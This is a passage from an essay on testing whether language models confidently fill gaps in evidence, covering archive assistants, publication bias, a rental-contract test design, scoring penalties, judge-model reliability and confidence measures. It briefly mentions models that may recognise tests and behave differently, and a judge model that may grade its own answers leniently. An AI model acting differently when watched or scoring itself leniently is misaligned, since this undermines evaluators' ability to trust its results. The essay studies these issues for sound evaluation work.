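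The strongest argument for the method is that it can give historians ideas to investigate. Sui and colleagues want models to suggest several possibilities that fit the evidence. If one suggestion is that a woman left town to join a relative, a historian can look for her in another town's records. A published suggestion would need a clear label, though, or later models could learn it as fact, as with the invented newspaper founder.

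### Instant answers from the archive

Most people who use AI to explore an archive aren't trained to look for what it lacks. Several major archives now have assistants that search an index of their holdings and answer questions in ordinary language. Finn and Khosrowi (2025), in *AI assistants in the archive and the lure of ‘instant history’*, accept that these assistants make archives more accessible, but worry that presenting them as a source of automatic answers about the past hides how archives work. Somebody's choices always shape the sources, archives are often incomplete, and turning them into history takes interpretation.

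Their argument is conceptual and includes no measured error rates, but the invented county shows how the problem could arise. Suppose someone asks an assistant what people there thought about food prices, and it retrieves ten of the 20,500 surviving letters. If its search is equally likely to pick any letter, the chance that all ten come from landowners is about 78% (0.976¹⁰). The assistant could accurately quote and cite all ten letters and still give a false impression of what people in the county thought.

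Nothing in those ten letters would reveal the problem, so telling the assistant to stay within its sources wouldn't help. The archive would have to describe the collection to the assistant, including who wrote the letters and which groups are mostly absent. The assistant could then answer that ten landowners considered food prices reasonable, and that very few labourers' letters survive from the period.

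Finn and Khosrowi recommend that archives describe the intended use of these assistants more carefully, especially to the public. That seems a sensible minimum, but users can easily ignore a general warning on the front page. Information about who is missing from the evidence would be more useful in the answer itself.

Archive assistants and critical confabulation pose opposite risks. An assistant may say nothing about the labourers because it retrieved no letters from them, while a model asked to reconstruct their views will produce something whether or not it has good grounds. A historian can manage both risks by checking the documents, but a member of the public who wants a quick answer probably won't check them.

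### Results that scientists never published

Much of the scientific record is missing too. If an experiment finds no effect, the researchers may not write it up, or a journal may reject it, so the published papers, like the landowners' letters, are only the part of the record that survived. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (Lee, 2026) cites a study of social science experiments in which researchers never wrote up roughly two-thirds of the null results.

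Lee also cites a comparison that gives some idea of the scale in psychology. In a sample of ordinary papers, 96% reported positive results. Among Registered Reports, which journals agree to publish whatever the outcome, the figure was 44%. If selective publication explained the whole difference, positive results would be about 30 times as likely to appear as negative ones:

(0.96 ÷ 0.04) ÷ (0.44 ÷ 0.56) ≈ 24 ÷ 0.79 ≈ 30

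That would be nearly as extreme as the 40-fold difference between the two groups of letters. Selection probably doesn't explain all of it, because researchers may choose Registered Reports for riskier ideas. In ordinary papers, they can also sometimes turn a null result into a positive one by trying several analyses and reporting the one that worked.

Chauhan (2026), in *Dead Science Walking*, argues that automated research systems could make this worse, and proposes a measure called the null result gap:

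gap = share of published hypotheses presented as successful − share of published hypotheses that are true

For psychology, Chauhan takes the first share to be about 92% and the second to be 36%, the proportion of 100 studies that other researchers replicated. The gap of 0.56 shows how far the literature overstates its success. Despite its name, the measure doesn't count missing null results, since both shares refer only to published work. The figure is also rough, because a failed replication doesn't prove that the original finding was false.

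Chauhan suggests that AI research systems could multiply the distortion by about 2.18, which is the product of three factors. A search might favour supporting papers by a factor of 1.4, a summary might make them sound more positive by 1.3, and an automated reviewer might prefer confident claims by 1.2. Related research gives some support to each factor, but they are rounded estimates and nobody measured them in a working system, so the direction of the effect is more believable than its size.

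Many early papers supported ego depletion, the idea that using self-control leaves people with less of it, but a large replication across many laboratories found little evidence for the effect. Chauhan warns that a system retrieving only the earlier papers could propose ego depletion as a promising basis for new research. A better search would solve this problem because the researchers published the replication, but it would not find a failed experiment that was never published.

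A model could allow for publication bias if it had learned how severe the bias is in a given field. It can learn about the bias in general from the many papers that discuss it. It might then treat five positive studies of a new therapy as weaker evidence than they appear, much as a historian allows for missing labourers' letters.

No one seems to have published a test of whether language models correct for unpublished null results. Lee proposes one but hasn't run it. It would use 200 to 500 completed clinical trials from a public registry, which lists trials whether or not anyone published the results. The models would see only what researchers knew at the start of each trial and would estimate its chance of success. Lee predicts that the models would be too optimistic about the trials that failed.

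The registry supplies the total count that most archives lack. The test should use trials that finished after the models' training data ended, so that a model can't just repeat an outcome from its training data. It should also cover more than medicine, because many articles mention that over 90% of drug candidates fail, and a model could do well by repeating that figure. Registered Reports in psychology would be a good addition. If a model were given only the hypotheses and predicted that nearly all would succeed, it would be reproducing the published record. A prediction closer to 44% would suggest that it had accounted for unpublished studies.

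## How to test whether a model fills gaps with confidence

Rental contracts are useful for testing gap-filling because the tester can decide what a contract says and then remove part of it. Suppose the tester writes 25 contracts, each with an unusual notice period, such as seven weeks. Each contract provides four versions of the task.

| Condition | What the model receives | A good reply |
|---|---|---|
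| Evidence present | The whole contract | Seven weeks |
| Evidence removed | The contract without its notice clause | This copy doesn't state a notice period |
| Gap marked | The contract with the words "clause 9 missing" in place of the notice clause | Clause 9 is missing and may contain the notice period |
| Never existed | The whole contract, and a question about the made-up Orrin Tenancy Code | No such code seems to exist |

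Unless the tester means to mark the gap, the deletion should leave no trace. If clause 10 follows clause 8, the numbering reveals the gap, so the tester should renumber the clauses. No other clause should mention the notice period.

The tester asks each question in two ways. "Does this contract set a notice period for the tenant, and if so, what is it?" is neutral, while "What notice period does this contract set for the tenant?" presupposes that there is one. Similarly, the tester asks separately whether the Orrin Tenancy Code exists and what notice period it sets.

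Each question should go in a new chat, so that one contract can't affect the answer about another. Asking everything five times gives 1,000 replies (25 × 4 × 2 × 5). Spreading these over several days helps. When Mohammadi ran one case ten times in a day, nine runs agreed, but three more runs six days later all gave the opposite answer, even though he used the setting meant to keep a model's answers constant. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks for its report *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, and scored consistency as well as accuracy.

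Adding contracts is more useful than adding repetitions, because five replies about one contract tend to be alike. With 25 contracts, a fabrication rate near 50% has a margin of error of up to about 20 percentage points, and with 100 contracts the margin falls to about 10. Mohammadi accounted for the similarity between replies by resampling whole cases, with each case's five replies kept together, when he calculated his confidence intervals.

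### What to record

For each reply, the tester records the answer, whether it says that evidence is missing, and the model's confidence. The tester can ask for the confidence in a follow-up message so that the request doesn't influence the answer. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) includes a reusable prompt that shows the model its earlier answer and offers ten labels, from "No chance" (0–10%) to "Almost certain" (90–100%).

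Replies that avoid a straight answer also need sorting, because some admit a gap and others make false claims. *DeclineCraft* includes a question about how many points of protection copper horse armour gives in the video game *Minecraft*. The right answer is 4, but the game's wiki didn't cover this armour until July 2025, after the cut-off for the documents the models could search. Gemma 4 31B replied that the supplied text didn't contain the answer. Qwen3 32B said that the armour wasn't a recognised item and "would provide 0 armor points", then gave the figure for golden armour. Llama 3.3 70B, answering without documents, made up a figure of 8.

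Only Gemma's reply was a proper abstention. Qwen had no basis for saying the armour didn't exist, and a player who trusted it would be as misinformed as one who trusted Llama. Similarly, if the notice clause is missing, "This copy doesn't state a notice period" is an abstention, but "You don't have to give notice" is an invented answer.

### What each hypothesis predicts

The replies about contracts with a deleted clause are the most useful for telling the hypotheses apart.

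| If the model… | "What notice period does it set?" | "Does it set a notice period?" | Confidence in invented answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| represents gaps and acts on them | Rarely invents one | Rarely invents one | Too few to measure |
| interpolates across gaps | Often invents one | Often invents one | About as high as with the whole contract |
| represents gaps without acting on them | Often invents one | Rarely invents one | Lower than with the whole contract |

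Marking the gap also helps show why the model invents answers. If adding the words "clause 9 missing" eliminates most of the invented answers, the model was probably failing to notice the gap. If the model still invents notice periods, noticing wasn't the main problem.

The results can't settle what happens inside the model. A good answer to the neutral question shows that the model can detect the gap, but the model may not have noticed the gap when asked for the notice period directly, because the neutral question might prompt a check that it wouldn't otherwise make. Only a probe could reveal an internal signal that affected neither the model's answers nor its stated confidence.

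### Confounds and controls

A model might answer correctly after the clause is gone because it already knows the fact. Choosing the notice periods at random makes this unlikely, and asking the same questions without the contract tests for it. *Knowing Before Answering* (2026) took both precautions, replacing the names in its documents and measuring how often models could answer without any documents. Real facts can work if they are newer than the model's training, as in *DeclineCraft*, but they need the same no-document test.

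A supposedly made-up thing, such as the Orrin Tenancy Code, may turn out to be real. A tester should search for it under several spellings and ask somebody else to look as well, because searching one large collection of text, as PhantomBench did, can miss a local scheme. People should also read the finished questions. *DeclineCraft* threw out 21 malformed ones, including some about items that don't exist in the game.

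Web search complicates both of these checks because it may find a fact that the tester removed, so the simplest control is to switch search off. To test a model that searches, the tester can supply a search tool that never returns the answer. In *Search Engines Never Say No* (2026), one version of the tool returned an empty list and another returned a message that no reliable results had been found. A third version's message also suggested answering "unknown", so it partly tested whether the models followed instructions. For searches that did return text, the researchers scanned all 266,969 passages that the models had seen and confirmed that none contained the answer.

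A tester should run the model both without search and with a search that finds nothing useful, because the results can differ. In *LiveBrowseComp* (2026), every model did worse when it searched with the supporting documents blocked than when it answered from memory. Irrelevant results seem to have led the models away from correct answers they could give from memory.

Some models will do well on the missing clauses simply because they abstain a lot. *DeclineCraft* includes Trust-Align 3B, whose developers trained it to abstain. It abstained on 89% of unanswerable questions, compared with 36% for the model it was built from, but it attempted only 44% of the answerable ones. Subtracting its abstention rate on answerable questions (56%) from its rate on unanswerable ones leaves 33 percentage points. A model that always abstains would get zero on this measure.

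The wording of a question can also give the test away. *DeclineCraft* removed questions containing words such as "new" and "recently", and chose the question-writing model whose answerable and unanswerable questions were hardest to tell apart by wording alone. The contract question is the same whether or not the clause is there, so only the question about the Orrin Tenancy Code could stand out. Mixing in similar questions about real but obscure housing laws would make it less noticeable, and would also catch a model that denies the existence of everything unfamiliar.

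A model may still detect that it is being tested. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, measures this by counting how often models' replies mention being tested and by asking models to tell tests from real use. It isn't clear how much this matters. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that reasoning models behave much the same even when they mention being tested, but also cites work in which a model behaved differently after recognising a test. A tester can at least compare the results with and without the replies that mention a test.

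### Scoring the replies

Suppose we ask two models 100 questions each with the evidence present and 100 with it removed. With the evidence, model A gets 90 right and 10 wrong, while model B gets 70 right and 5 wrong and abstains on 25. Without it, A invents 60 answers and B invents 10, and they abstain on the rest.

Counting only correct answers puts A ahead, 90 to 70. That ignores the wrong answers, of which A gave 70 in all and B gave 15. If each wrong answer costs k points and an abstention scores zero, then:

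A's score = 90 − 70k

B's score = 70 − 15k

At a penalty of 3, A scores 90 − 210 = −120 and B scores 70 − 45 = 25. The second column below gives the confidence threshold for each penalty under the rule Kalai and colleagues propose.

| Penalty k | Confidence threshold | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 90 | 70 |
| 0.25 | 0.20 | 72.5 | 66.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 55 | 62.5 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 20 | 55 |
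| 3 | 0.75 | −120 | 25 |
| 9 | 0.90 | −540 | −65 |

The two models tie when 90 − 70k = 70 − 15k, so the penalty k is 4/11, or about 0.36. That corresponds to a confidence threshold of about 27%, so A is the better choice only for someone who would want an answer even when it is more likely to be wrong than right. At a penalty of 9, a model that abstained on every question would score zero and beat both.

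The ranking also depends on the share of questions that lack evidence, which the tester set at half. If only 5 in every 100 did, A would average 85.5 right and 12.5 wrong answers, and B would average 66.5 right and 5.25 wrong. At a penalty of 3, their scores would be 48 and 50.75, nearly a tie. A single score therefore combines two choices that depend on the user: the penalty and the share of questions that lack evidence. Publishing the separate rates, including A's fabrication rate of 60% and B's of 10%, is more useful because a hospital and a quiz app can then each apply their own penalty.

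### Can another model do the marking?

One person could read 1,000 replies about rental contracts, but larger tests usually use a judge model. To check the judge, people label a sample of replies without seeing the judge's labels, and the tester compares the two sets. For *DeclineCraft*, three people labelled 70 replies, and the judge matched the majority on 96% of them. Most of the disagreements were over replies that first abstained and then denied that the thing existed.

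Raw agreement can flatter a judge. If people label 90 of 100 replies as invented answers, a judge that calls all 100 invented will agree with them 90% of the time without telling anything apart. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Chance agreement is also 90% in this example, so kappa is zero. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judge models on a popular set of human preferences between chatbot answers. Raw agreement with people was 79% to 85%, but kappa was 0.38 to 0.51. The raw figure leaves out comparisons that people called a tie, which probably explains part of the difference.

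Asking the same judge several times doesn't help much. Norman and colleagues found two judges that gave almost the same verdicts on every run but noticeably favoured answers based on their position. In Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, taking the majority of five votes instead of a single vote raised a small judge's accuracy only from 46.3% to 48.2%, because it kept making the same mistakes. A newer judge wasn't reliably better either. The researchers recommend keeping the raw output and reporting how many verdicts the scoring program failed to read. In one of their own experiments, a verdict the program couldn't read in the first round automatically counted as a vote for answer A.

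A judge's reliability also depends on what it has to decide. Mohammadi's part-by-part pilot first used a simple set of labels, and he agreed with the judge on 28 of 30 parts. After he added a label for correct answers that also made an unsupported claim, they agreed on only 18 of another 30. Five of the twelve disagreements were his own mistakes. Both he and the judge could easily tell whether a model had answered, but not whether it had slightly overstated its source. Evaluators should measure agreement separately for each label, and again whenever the labels or the judge change.

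Changing the judge can erase a difference between models. With Claude Haiku 4.5 as the judge, Haiku handled 54% of the parts properly and Llama 3.1 8B 44%. When Mohammadi had Claude Sonnet 5.5 mark the same replies, the figures fell to 30% and 32%, and the difference was no longer distinguishable from zero. Sonnet found more added claims in both models' answers, but especially in Haiku's. Haiku may have graded its own answers leniently, or its errors may just have been harder to spot. It would be wise to report results from at least two judges, preferably from different companies.

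Ready-made "faithfulness" metrics are a poor test of whether a model fills gaps with confidence. One of them, RAGAS, is designed to measure the share of a reply's statements that the source supports, not to reward honest abstention. Suppose a reply correctly gives the rent and the deposit, then adds "I don't have information about the notice period". If RAGAS counts that last sentence as unsupported, the reply scores 2/3, the same as if it had invented a notice period. Mohammadi ran into this problem when he tried RAGAS on 20 replies. It gave all of them less than full marks, including five that he considered free of unsupported claims.

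### Stated confidence or agreement?

A tester can ask a model how confident it is, or ask it the same question repeatedly and measure how often its answers agree. *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2025) defines agreement as the share of answers that match the most common one, so 6 matching answers out of 10 gives 0.6. It cites earlier work in which agreement often separated right answers from wrong ones better than stated confidence did.

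Research from 2026 is divided on whether agreement among a model's repeated answers is a better signal than its stated confidence. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Kumar and Garg, 2026) compared the two in five small Qwen 2.5 models, using ten answers per question. It measured *resolution*, which is high when accuracy differs a lot between confident and unconfident answers. A forecaster who gives the annual average chance of rain every day has a resolution of zero. On 842 questions, agreement had a resolution of 0.064 and stated confidence had 0.032.

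Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, found the opposite in DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5. Stated confidence separated right from wrong answers better than agreement did, with AUROCs of 0.956 and 0.937 compared with 0.765 and 0.790.

These models are newer and may be better at judging their own answers. But Meyer and colleagues compared each answer with only three others, so agreement could take just four values, and the two models made only 17 errors between them on 99 questions each. These results aren't enough to show which method works better.

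Both measures have known weaknesses. In six of those 17 errors, the model gave the same wrong answer every time. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) reports that such errors stay as common or become more common as models get larger.

Stated confidence depends heavily on how the tester asks for it. Ghosh and colleagues asked models for a percentage, a verbal label, and a choice between answering and passing. The three measures barely correlated, with coefficients between −0.07 and 0.25. The models gave a confidence of at least 90% in about 87% of cases, but passed on 27% of those questions when a wrong answer would lose two points. The larger models in Meyer and colleagues' study were more consistent, though rewording the request still moved 4% to 9% of answers across an 80% confidence threshold.

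Models can also be far too confident. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) found average stated confidence 60 to 78 percentage points above accuracy in the models it audited. Stated confidence also may not measure how likely an answer is to be right. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, found that it was a much better predictor of whether a model would later stand by its answer or abstain than of whether the answer was right.

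None of these comparisons focused on missing evidence, where a model's answers can agree even when it is guessing. A made-up birthday could be any of 365 dates, so it may change each time, as it did when DeepSeek-V3 was asked for Adam Kalai's. A made-up notice period may be "one month" every time because that period is so common in contracts. Agreement between answers therefore doesn't show that the model had a source, although disagreement is good evidence that it was guessing.

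It makes sense to record both and check which better separates answers based on the contract from invented ones. The most direct measure of confident gap-filling is the share of replies in which the model invents an answer and states at least 80% confidence in it. If a model invents answers to 60 of 100 questions and states that level of confidence in 45 of those answers, the rate is 45%. Because wording affects confidence, a difference of a few percentage points between two models wouldn't mean much.

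### Testing whether a model can reason from silence

In all the tests so far, a model does well by saying that evidence is missing. But sometimes missing evidence is informative, and "no" is a better answer than "I don't know". *When Absence Is Evidence* (Min, Edemacu and colleagues, 2026) introduces CROWN-QA, the closest published test of whether models can tell when missing evidence supports a "no".

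For example, a tester can ask the model whether any paper at a conference had "calibrated retrieval" in its title, and show it a list of titles that don't contain the phrase. The correct answer is "no" if the list is the official index of the whole conference, but "unknown" if it is the first 20 results of a keyword search or a complete index of the main track only. The titles are the same in each case, so the model can work out the right answer only from the description of the list.

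The test used 2,500 pairs like this, in which one list covered the question and the other didn't. Without special instructions, Qwen3.5-9B, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemma 4 12B wrongly answered "no" to 37%, 41% and 76% of the questions whose answer was unknown. They got both halves of a pair right 43%, 48% and 23% of the time. Explaining the rule and asking for step-by-step reasoning raised the share of pairs they got right to 68%, 80% and 71%.

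Even with that help, the models did badly when they had to infer from the type of source whether a list was complete. In pairs with one complete list and one partial list, they got both right only 6% to 15% of the time, mostly because they treated partial lists as complete. The researchers decided the right answers by their own rules, so a reader might dispute some of the subtler cases. But the models also struggled with lists of real conference papers. With the same instructions, Haiku recognised 98% of the lists that were complete for only part of the question, but 28% of those that contained only some of the titles.

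A model that does its own searching also has to look in the right places before it says something doesn't exist. *GroundEval* (Flynt, 2026) tests this with a simulated company's files. Each question comes with a list of places where the record ought to be, and a program checks the search log to see whether the model looked there. In one case, the model said that nobody had created a certain page, but the page existed and the model had never opened it. Two judge models that saw only the question and the reply scored the reply 0.85 and 0.90 out of 1. They couldn't have known the page existed, which is a good reason to score the search log as well as the answer.

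Flynt gives the program the list of places to look, and Min and colleagues give the model a description of what its list covers. No published study seems to ask a model to work out for itself which records a claim would have left. The following test is therefore a proposal:

1. Collect claims that would leave very different amounts of evidence, such as that a town had a daily newspaper in 1900 and that a particular laundress there could read music.
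2. For each claim, ask the model how likely it is to be true, which sources would exist if it were, and how likely a search would be to find at least one of them.
3. Tell the model that a thorough search found nothing, and ask again how likely the claim is.
4. Compare the new probability with the one that Bayes' rule gives from the model's own estimates.

Suppose the model initially assigns a probability of 0.3 to both claims, and estimates that a search would find evidence of a real newspaper 90% of the time but of the laundress's skill only 10% of the time. As with the printing press, an empty search should then lower the first probability to about 0.04 and the second only to about 0.28. A model that drops to 0.04 for both is treating every empty search as strong evidence against the claim, while one that stays at 0.3 for both is ignoring the empty searches. The tester could then repeat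 the third step with a weaker search, such as one that covered only newspapers from the wrong decade, which should hardly change the probabilities.

This checks whether the model's numbers are consistent with each other, but not whether its estimates of surviving evidence are accurate. To check that, the tester needs examples that are known to have existed. For instance, if a trade directory from 1900 lists 60 shops in a town and 12 of them appear in a digitised newspaper archive, the chance that a listed shop left a trace there is about 20%. The tester can compare that figure with the model's estimate. The true figure for all shops is probably lower, since businesses too small for the directory were probably also less likely to appear in the newspaper.
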